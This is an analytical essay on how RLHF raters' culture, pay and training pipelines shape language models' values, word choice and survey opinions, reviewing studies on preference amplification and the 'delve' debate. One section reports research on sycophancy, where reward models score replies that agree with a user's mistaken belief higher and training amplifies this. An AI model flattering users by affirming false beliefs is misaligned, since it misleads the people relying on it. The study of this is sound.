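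Countries are easy to tell apart by people's answers to direct questions about values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to guess a person's country from their survey answers, using 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the model used all of a person's answers at once, and many small differences can identify a country even if no single question separates it sharply from the others.

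Family advice seems to fall between these two findings. The survey that Agarwal and colleagues used asks whether children should learn qualities such as independence and obedience, which is similar to what Answers A and B disagree about. But a rater who believes in obedience may still prefer a casual reply to a son who has already decided to stay where he is. Answers to abstract questions about family duty therefore probably differ more between countries than preference labels would.

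Raters also can't choose a value that none of the answers expresses. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security. A group of raters in Manila that strongly preferred dutiful advice would usually have none to choose, so its labels would reflect other differences between the answers, such as length or politeness.

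A rater's country seems to matter least where one answer is plainly better, though there is little direct evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), one rater in India and one in Nigeria judged the same 100 sets of three stories, deciding which of two stories had a plot closer to the third. They agreed on 86 sets. The right choice was less clear in the 36 sets where the two candidates came from different AI models and neither model had written the third story, and there the raters agreed only 75% of the time. With just one rater per country, the study can't show whether the disagreements came from nationality or from the two individuals.

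### Which model wins

A buyer may also use ratings to choose between whole models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of raters changes which model scores best. The researchers paid 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models and score the replies from 1 to 100. Participants chose their own subjects, so people in different countries did not judge identical answers. To make the groups more comparable, the researchers ranked the models using only participants who had held equal numbers of ordinary, value-related and controversial conversations.

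The ranking changed with the raters' region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. But random groups of 100 people also disagreed about the winner, and any of the top ten models had a fair chance of coming first, so part of the regional differences is probably chance. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not on ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

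Before the conversations, the participants rated how important various qualities are in an assistant. They broadly agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were more divided about whether it should reflect their values, where the average was 54 and the scores spread almost twice as widely. These scores fit the other evidence that people disagree most about values, although people who agree that facts matter can still disagree about which answer is correct.

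Kirk and colleagues also simulated a buyer who lets a small group choose one model for everybody in a country. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than the models mixed groups chose, so it can matter which Americans a buyer hires. Even the model Americans chose most often was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

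### Who takes part

The people in these studies had better conditions than most vendors' raters. PRISM paid £9 an hour, while Sama's junior labellers took home less than $1.50. PRISM also gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they had no official view to guess. Raters who hide disagreements to protect their scores might show smaller differences between countries than these participants did. Raters in the same country might also share a mistaken idea of what Americans like, which would look like a cultural difference.

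Davani and colleagues found one sign that people outside the West may be less willing to admit doubt. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. The African participants probably did not understand English internet comments better than the Western ones did. People who have to claim fluent English to get paid work may be reluctant to admit confusion, although the researchers did not test this.

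Raters are not typical of their countries either. For a separate dataset of preference labels, Zhang and colleagues hired raters through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They asked the company to recruit raters who matched each country's AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity. Of the 1,192 Indian raters, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had completed some education after secondary school. The company required some English, and the instructions were in English even for people who rated answers in Hindi. A buyer who only wants cheap labels is unlikely to get a more representative group than this well-funded project, which set out to be representative.

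This supports an argument that hiring raters abroad changes a model's values less than it might seem. English-speaking graduates in Nairobi or Manila may have more in common with an American buyer than with most of their compatriots. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, 77% of the American raters and 82% of the Indian raters had a similar level of education. Lee and colleagues found that raters' judgments of hate speech varied with education as well as with country. Buyers may narrow the gap further by testing candidates for agreement with their own staff, as OpenAI did.

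But education and English do not remove the differences on offensive language. All the participants in the 21-country study claimed good English, and regional differences remained after Davani and colleagues accounted for age, gender and self-rated social status. The argument is therefore more convincing for everyday advice, where even nationally representative samples gave similar answers, than for religion or sexuality. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to graduates and non-graduates in both Nairobi and Ohio. If the argument is right, the Nairobi graduates should agree more often with the Ohio graduates than with the Nairobi non-graduates.

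Few studies include enough people from the countries where vendors have hired the most raters. The 21-country study covers Ghana, Nigeria, India and Brazil, but not Kenya, Venezuela or the Philippines. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge their models' answers, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They also note that over 40% of PRISM's participants come from Britain and the United States. Results from nearby countries are a poor substitute. In the ratings of offensive comments, country explained about four times as much of the variation as region did, so we can learn little from results in Ghana or Nigeria about how Kenyans would judge the same answers.

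## From labels to model behaviour: mathematics and training experiments

Suppose a pool of raters chooses dutiful replies like Answer A slightly more often than the buyer's users would. Culture or working conditions could cause this lean, since experiments have found that both can shift some judgements. The lean reaches users only if the reward model learns it from the labels and the assistant learns it from the reward model. In theory, these two steps can turn a small lean into a large one. In experiments, ordinary preference labels have changed models' opinions much less than the theory allows, and the answers a model imitates at the start of post-training seem to matter more.

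### What the reward model learns

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two answers' scores, or rewards, into the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

> chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

This is the same logistic curve that gave a 73% chance for a one-point gap in InstructGPT's reward model. A two-point gap gives 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate rewards from choices. If raters choose B over A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

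The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each pair of answers has one fixed chance of going either way, and that disagreements between raters are noise around it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk drop this assumption. They let the rewards depend on the rater's state, meaning her mood, attention and self-control while she works. The labels then show an average over all the states that raters were in:

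> observed chance = average, over raters' states, of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap in that state))

Suppose that rested raters choose Answer A 40% of the time and distressed raters choose it 55% of the time. If distressed raters produce a fifth of the labels, 43% of all labels will favour Answer A. The reward model fits that 43% because the data doesn't record which labels came from distressed raters. In general, the labels shift by the share of affected labels times the size of the effect, which here is 20% of 15 points, or 3 points.

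Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained raters reward answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have not found such a shift in any real dataset, and they call their own numbers illustrative. If they are right, a model trained on those labels should offer more of this support than other models when a user is grieving or lonely, but not when a user asks for a train timetable. They propose an audit, and their planned pilot study would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model called Tulu 3. The pilot would show whether they can measure this style reliably, but not whether raters' distress caused it. Establishing the cause would take vendors' records or a controlled experiment.

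### Why averaging removes some errors and keeps others

Averaging removes random error, as with the tired raters who chose by chance, but keeps a tilt that every label shares. For a preference with true share p, a shared tilt b and n independent labels, the typical error of the average follows this rule:

> (typical error)² = b² + p(1 − p) ÷ n

Collecting more labels shrinks only the second term. The square root of that term is the standard error, the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance.

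In a hypothetical example, a buyer has $10,000 to estimate how often people prefer answers like A to answers like B, and the true split is close to even. One pool of raters charges $0.50 a label, and the other charges $5 and has no systematic bias.

| | Cheap pool | Expensive pool |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for $10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard error | 0.35 points | 1.12 points |
| Typical error if the cheap pool has no tilt | 0.35 points | 1.12 points |
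| Typical error if the cheap pool tilts by 1.06 points | 1.12 points | 1.12 points |
| Typical error if the cheap pool tilts by 3 points | 3.02 points | 1.12 points |

The cheap pool is the better buy until its tilt passes about 1.06 percentage points. With a tilt of 3 points, its 20,000 labels are no more accurate than 274 labels from the expensive pool, which would cost $1,370. A larger budget lowers the threshold because it reduces chance error in both pools but not the tilt. With $100,000, the cheap pool becomes the worse choice once its tilt passes about 0.34 points.

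The buyer would have trouble noticing such a tilt. If it spent $10,000 on each pool, the difference between their results would have a standard error of about 1.17 points, which is larger than the tilt itself. The expensive pool may also have its own tilt. Well-paid native speakers, for example, overlooked errors in confident answers. Paying more improves accuracy only if the better-paid raters have a smaller shared tilt. If their tilt is 2 points, the cheap pool is worse only when its tilt exceeds about 2.26 points.

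Small groups of raters share some errors that the rest of the pool doesn't make. Two hundred people in one office may hear the same advice from their team leader, while people in another office hear different advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics to show how much these shared errors reduce the information in a sample. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

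If the same formula applied to the cheap pool's 20,000 labels, in groups of 200, they would provide as much information as about 957 independent labels, fewer than the expensive pool's 2,000. The cheap pool would then be less accurate even with no overall tilt. A buyer that used only one office would be worse off, because it could not tell that office's habits from the preferences of people in general.

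### How training can enlarge a preference

A reward model that learns a 54% preference has learned something close to indifference. The assistant's training can still turn it into a strong habit. In the standard theory, the best compromise between high rewards and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a simple form:

> new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × e^(reward ÷ λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. A small λ lets the model move further.

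In a second invented example, raters prefer Answer A to Answer B 54% of the time, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. A 54% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.16. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^1.6, or about 5, so the model ends up giving A about 83% of the time. It would give A 54% of the time, matching the raters, if λ were 1, and 96% of the time if λ were 0.05.

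The reward model has learned exactly how often raters prefer A. Training the assistant against it enlarges that preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that in certain cases this process can push a preference to 100% against 0%, which is called preference collapse. The minority's view then disappears from the model's answers. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave Answer A only 20% of the time, the same training would raise this to about 55%.

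Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a trait more common. They study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait, including deference to parents. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to earn higher rewards, with extra weight on the very highest. The trait also has to vary across the starting model's answers. If the model hardly ever writes a dutiful reply, training can do little to make such replies more common, even if raters would prefer them.

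Because training gives extra weight to top-scoring answers, a model can end up favouring a kind of reply that raters chose less often overall. Suppose a model gives the son a casual reply half the time and each of ten dutiful replies 5% of the time. Raters choose nine of the dutiful replies over the casual one only 45% of the time. The tenth is unusually warm, and they choose it over the casual one 70% of the time. Overall, they choose the dutiful reply in 47.5% of comparisons. But after ideal training with λ at 0.1, the model gives the tenth reply more than 99% of the time. A buyer who counted the labels would wrongly expect the assistant to become slightly more casual.

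Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Selecting from more replies made the final reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

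That experiment supports the second half of the mechanism, in which a model learns whatever the reward favours. It doesn't link the reward model's tilt to any particular raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the tilt may arise because raters like answers that feel supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, raters' schooling would matter even for questions of fact.

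They also work out the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from growing, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. A buyer could correct a lean towards filial duty in the same way, but it would first have to know the lean existed, decide how much was too much, and build a reliable detector for it.

### The opinions a model learns first

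Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions through each stage of post-training. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as abortion, immigration and family. They adapted the questions from ones people had asked chatbots for the PRISM dataset. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the subject, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

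The researchers used two datasets for the first stage, supervised fine-tuning: WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of this change came in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, the same model was 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral.

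The differences match what the datasets contain. Of the WildChat conversations on these subjects, 72% were neutral, and in a sample of 500 of the neutral ones, 62% were refusals to discuss the subject. In Alpaca, 67% supported the position in question. People generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. Training on them also teaches it opinions, though nobody chose the datasets for that purpose.

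Preference learning came next, using two popular public datasets and three algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it did little to change the opinions from the first stage. Their conclusion is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but less so for climate change, where one algorithm made models 27 points more likely to support action. Still, most changes were smaller than those from imitation.

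They attribute the small changes to the pairs of answers that raters or AI models had judged. In most pairs, the two answers took nearly the same stance on immigration and differed in length, tone or style, so the label carried almost no information about which stance was preferred.

An earlier audit of public datasets appears to support this. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted 6,501 texts from a well-known Anthropic dataset into seven kinds of value and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The dataset comes from the 2022 project in which raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The values in the winning and losing answers were almost identical:

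| Value | Winning answers | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Each pair in this dataset contains the same conversation with two different final replies. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it probably saw the same opening both times and never reached the final replies. Its categories are also too broad to separate the two answers to the son's question. Answers A and B could both count as empathy, or as wisdom, even though they disagree about what he should do. The stance measurements in *Value Drifts* are better evidence that most pairs have little value content.

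The audit is more useful for showing how often each kind of value appears. Justice and rights made up less than 2% of the Anthropic data and 0.04% of the comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, so raters of such data have few chances to express a view on these subjects. Obi and colleagues also found that some of the preferred replies were offensive, including one that answered a request to make society worse for women with a joke about redefining the word "woman".

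### When the two answers really disagree

To find out whether preference learning could change a model's opinions at all, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the answers clearly disagreed. For 9,453 prompts, a model wrote one reply in favour of a position and one against. The researchers trained one set of models to prefer the replies in favour and another to prefer the replies against, using three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting version of the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the labels. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting version.

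The table gives the results for the smallest Llama model after training on WildChat. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in how often its answers took the side the labels favoured.

| Subject | Side the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Abortion | In favour | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Immigration | Against | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Immigration | In favour | 0 | +53 | +15 |
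| Family | Traditional | +4 | +20 | +1 |
| Family | Non-traditional | 0 | +21 | +1 |

Training the same starting model on the same labels moved its answers on abortion by 90 points with one algorithm and by 1 point or less with the other two. The developer's choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than anything about the raters. The model's answers on family were also harder to shift than those on abortion, although the researchers defined family mostly by attitudes to traditional and non-traditional relationships rather than by what a son owes his mother.

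The PPO results are hard to reconcile with the 83% example. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to the penalty, and their models did move somewhat more under a weaker one. But at their usual penalty of 0.05, the formula for ideal training predicts large changes if the reward model had learned a clear difference between the two sides. Perhaps their reward model had barely learned the difference, or training stopped long before the ideal point. The formula shows a buyer how far a lean could grow, but real training may stop well short of that.

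### Mixing opinions in known proportions

Raters in a real pool don't all agree, so a more realistic experiment would mix opinions. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues built training data from American opinion surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 for the political parties. They put half of the questions for each comparison into the training data, in 25 wordings each, and held back the other half to see whether a shift in the model's opinions would spread to new questions.

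For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven datasets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with imitation of example answers, and some then added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to a question and learns from those that match a target answer. Every stage before the last used evenly balanced data.

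If a model simply copied its data, a dataset with 70% Democratic answers would produce a model that sided with Democrats about 70% of the time. The researchers called any excess over the share in the data "amplification", so an amplification of 15 points would turn 70% into 85%. The table shows the average amplification over the three models and the three pairs of groups. A negative figure means the model's answers were less one-sided than its data.

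| Training path | Questions in the training data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | +15 | −5 |
| Imitation, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Imitation, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On questions that the training data covered, the models amplified the majority's view in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and groups. This happened even when unrelated material was mixed in, as it is in real training, where opinions make up only a small part of the data. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority in their data, but less than the data did. A rater pool's views on family duty may therefore strongly affect a model's advice about mothers but only slightly affect its advice about neighbours.

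Some of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues counted only the model's most likely answer to each question. A model that had learned a 70–30 split exactly would choose the majority's answer every time and score 100%. When they used the model's full set of probabilities instead, amplification persisted but was smaller on every path, and it fell most for imitation alone. Users who get a fresh answer each time would see amplification closer to this lower level.

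Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models still leaned towards the group that supplied most of the data, but roughly in proportion to its share. Many current assistants reason before they reply, so the figures for direct answers probably overstate the effect in recent products. The reasoning in this experiment was unusual, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote most of the examples and the researchers told it which answer to justify.

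In this experiment, a second round of imitation training on balanced data removed a model's political lean, whatever the model had learned before. With DPO, a strongly Republican model changed little unless the new data was clearly Democratic, and the reverse held for a strongly Democratic model. When DPO and then GRPO followed the imitation stage, 4 of 11 Llama models and 8 of 11 OLMo models never reached an even balance on any mixture of data. If early raters gave a model a lean, hiring a more varied pool to compare its answers later might not remove it.

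The lean also passed from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had pairs of trained models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these answers, a method known as distillation. Although none of the questions asked for an opinion, the smaller models leaned the same way as the models that had supplied the answers, for every path, test and pair of groups. Screening the mathematics answers for political bias would presumably not have prevented this.

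The survey data is more uniform than raters' answers. Every answer that stood for Republicans was the most common Republican answer, even on questions where 45% of Republicans might have said something else. A pool in which 70% of raters come from the Philippines would not give the "Filipino" answer 70% of the time, because people in any country often disagree with one another. Both groups in each comparison were American. Neither this study nor *Value Drifts* varied where the raters lived, and neither used raters' answers to train the models in the first stage.

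### Writing answers and comparing them

These results suggest that, at least for opinions, buyers should worry more about who writes demonstrations than about who compares answers. A rater in Manila who writes the reply to the son decides what it says about mothers. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so the results from model-written examples are a reasonable guide to what human demonstrations would do, though not a direct test. A few people may also produce much of the data, as they did for WebGPT.

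Raters who compare answers probably have less influence on a model's opinions, because the two replies they see usually take much the same stance. Labels from low-wage pools are therefore more likely to change how an assistant sounds than what it recommends. But when the replies do differ in stance, as when one refuses a request and the other complies, training could greatly amplify a small preference that raters share, depending on the algorithm.

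Developers can avoid human demonstrations by having a model write them, as Alpaca's developers did. This removes raters from the stage where they probably have the most influence, but their influence can still reach the new model indirectly. The Llama model that stayed neutral on immigration learned to do so from WildChat, where many of ChatGPT's replies were refusals. OpenAI's raters had helped train ChatGPT, although the company's instructions may explain ChatGPT's caution just as well.

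## Traces in released models: word choice and survey answers

Researchers who cannot see a company's labels can still look for signs of its raters in the finished model. So far they have mostly studied the words that assistants overuse and the answers they give to opinion surveys. These clues seem to conflict, because some people hear African English in ChatGPT's prose, while its survey answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. The evidence for African English is weak. There is stronger evidence that the survey answers lean Western, but raters are only one of several possible causes.

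### Did Nigerian raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that an email he had received about a new project contained the word "delve", which he considered a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew over 17 million views and angry replies from Nigerians and others, some of whom had learned such words at school. Nine days later the journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in The Guardian. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States, and that the African workers who trained ChatGPT had supplied examples in their own English. The programmer Simon Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*.

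Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wondered on LinkedIn whether Nigerian raters were also the reason ChatGPT writes overly polite emails. If so, they might have made it prefer Answer A, the formal and dutiful reply to the son whose mother wants him home.

The theory depends on Nigerians using "delve" unusually often, and the evidence for that is mixed. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched the International Corpus of English, which holds samples of about a million words for most national varieties. They found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news for "delve into". It was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and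 India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana came near the top. But the phrase became almost three times as common across the whole collection in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. If the country figures include 2023 or later, they may partly reflect where journalists use chatbots.

A third search supports Hern. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found that pairs of neighbouring words containing "delve" were about four times as common in a sample of written Nigerian English as in an American one. But the Nigerian sample of 400,000 words contained only five such pairs, compared with one expected at the American rate. One use of "delve" can belong to two pairs, so the five could come from as few as three uses, perhaps all by the same writer. None of the three searches looked specifically at business English, so Hern's narrower claim may still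 be right.

There is also little public evidence that Nigerians rated ChatGPT's answers. The 18 InstructGPT contractors whose nationalities OpenAI published included only one African, a Zimbabwean. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled toxic text. OpenAI may have hired other people for ChatGPT, but Hern's theory would then depend on raters whom nobody outside the company has counted.

"Delve" may not be the most telling word to study. It was ninth on one 2024 list of ChatGPT's most common words, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry", and thirty-sixth on another. Ugwuanyi argues that commentators singled it out because they already regarded African English as odd.

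### Do raters prefer these words?

A better test of the theory is to find out at what stage of training the words appear and whether raters like them. Juzek and Ward started with 26.7 million biomedical abstracts, in which the use of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 times per million words between 2020 and 2024. They selected 21 words that had spread for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when it rewrote 10,000 older abstracts. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia and in a large collection of news, so the overuse probably did not come simply from copying the frequencies in ChatGPT's training text.

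They then compared Meta's Llama 2 base model with the chat model that Meta made from it by post-training. They measured how surprising the next word in an abstract was, given each model's predictions. A lower figure means less surprise.

| Abstracts | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's versions were clearly more predictable to the chat model. Meta's post-training therefore seems to have moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's style. The comparison can't isolate the raters' influence, because post-training also includes demonstrations and the buyer's instructions. ChatGPT's abstracts may also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the 21 words.

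Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one with several of the words and one with none. Contrary to Juzek and Ward's expectations, participants did not prefer the abstracts with the words. When the first sentence of an abstract contained "delve", about 58% chose the other version. For the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the version with the favoured words, a difference that chance could easily explain. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, their 2024 experiment could not show how raters had reacted to the word two years earlier. They had also made ChatGPT insert the words, which did not always fit the text.

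Their second experiment, reported in Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem. The base and post-trained versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2, each continued nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times against 4.3. The researchers scored each word by how much its use had grown. They then had the post-trained model write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and made 30 pairs, each matching a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of the same length.

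The study recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and paid them about $15 an hour. Almost half failed checks on attention or speed, which left 4,039 usable ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the model's favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their experiment supports it less strongly than that suggests. The simple test that supports them treats every rating as independent, although each participant contributed about 19 ratings and some people leaned consistently one way. Their second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero rather than from 50%. The figures they report imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about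 one time in eight. The preference may well be real, and training can enlarge small preferences.

The experiment also can't settle the dispute about "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of 20 other well-known "AI words". It had no comparison group from richer countries, so Americans might prefer the same abstracts just as often. Participants disliked "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. They chose the higher-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% otherwise.

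Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. Age could matter, since raters tend to be young and almost all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. People who skim an unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, much as hurried raters trust a confident tone. In that case working conditions would explain the preference, and a rushed rater in Ohio would share it. To test this, researchers could show the same 30 pairs to people in Nigeria and the United States and give half of each group too little time to read them.

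### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

Chooi looked for traces of raters' English in released models without using any raters. Scale AI's platform Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians had helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have moved only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English. Chooi skipped Llama 3, released six weeks after the cutoff, because Nigerians could still have worked on it.

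The comparison used four models, the base and chat versions from each generation. Each model answered the same two public sets of prompts, which included requests for a travel blog post about Hawaii and for the names of actors who had started on Broadway. Chooi then counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in each model's answers and in the two samples of human English.

The Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure, compares two such lists of counts. It is 0 if two texts use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common. A model's distance from American English minus its distance from Nigerian English is positive if the model is closer to Nigerian English and negative if it is closer to American English. A larger positive figure means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to American English.

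| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Both base models start at 0.0149. Post-training raised this figure to 0.0182 in Llama 2 and lowered it to 0.0133 in Llama 3.1, as the theory predicts. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 may have inherited its style from Nigerian raters.

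The separate distances make the result less impressive. Both chat models were further from both kinds of English than their base models. Llama 2 moved away from Nigerian English by 0.0033 and from American English by 0.0066, and Llama 3.1 moved away from both by 0.016 or more. Chooi gives no margins of error, and the two generations' shifts differ by only 0.0049.

The base models are also closer to Nigerian English than to American English, although no rater had influenced them and most of their training text was probably American, so the measure must reflect something besides nationality. Chooi acknowledges that the two samples may differ in genre. The word pairs that distinguish them also suggest this. The American list includes "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which are common in stories, while the Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be" and "by the", which suit essays and reports.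 If the Nigerian sample is more formal, Llama 2 may have moved towards formal writing in general.

Contractions are the most concrete sign of a Nigerian influence. Post-training made Llama 2 favour "it is" and "is not", but moved Llama 3.1 towards "it's". Nigerians often learn English at school and tend to treat formal usage as a mark of education, so raters there might well have preferred the full forms. Chooi argues that if post-training always made models formal, Llama 3.1 would have avoided contractions too. But Meta could have asked for a friendlier tone in the later model. Raters also tend to be young, and a survey at one Nigerian college found that 87% of students used contractions in their writing.

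The "delve" counts don't fit the theory. Llama 2's chat model produced seven pairs containing the word, out of about 224,000. Llama 3.1's chat model, which came after Nigerians had lost access to the platform, produced 12 out of about 244,000, a rate more than 50% higher. Chooi points out that Llama 2 used "delve" eight times as often after post-training, and Llama 3.1 only six times as often. But Llama 2's base model produced only one such pair and Llama 3.1's only two, and Chooi draws no firm conclusion from the ratios.

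The natural experiment also depends on Nigerians having rated Llama 2's answers, which nobody has shown. Chooi considers it "highly likely" that Meta used Scale AI, in which Meta later bought a 49% stake. Even if it did, Scale AI could have assigned the work to people in other countries, and much of the work on Remotasks involved images. Llama 3.1 might also have been trained on Nigerian labels, because it was released four months after the shutdown and Meta had no obvious reason to discard older data.

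Some reward models are biased against African American Language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in that dialect and in the English of most white Americans. The models often scored the African American versions lower, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on them, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a less consistent bias. Eight reward models scored the two dialects differently by more than chance would explain, but every model preferred one dialect on some topics and the other on the rest. Among AI2's reward models, the average preference switched from standard English to African American English when the starting model was instruction-tuned. A reward model's dialect preference is therefore a poor guide to how its raters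 speak.

Some of the style that people attribute to raters could also come from web writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines assistants' fondness for epanorthosis, in which a writer corrects a phrase to make it stronger. Advertising copy, motivational posts and company landing pages often use it. The paper treats preference learning as the more important source, but by its own account this is an inference from Juzek and Ward's work on words, made without comparing base models with trained ones.

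### Whose survey answers do models give?

To study a model's opinions, researchers give it questions from a survey that people in many countries have answered, then calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's. Anthropic's researchers did this early with one of the company's own models, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories. One of the ten was whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, which is close to the difference between Answers A and B.

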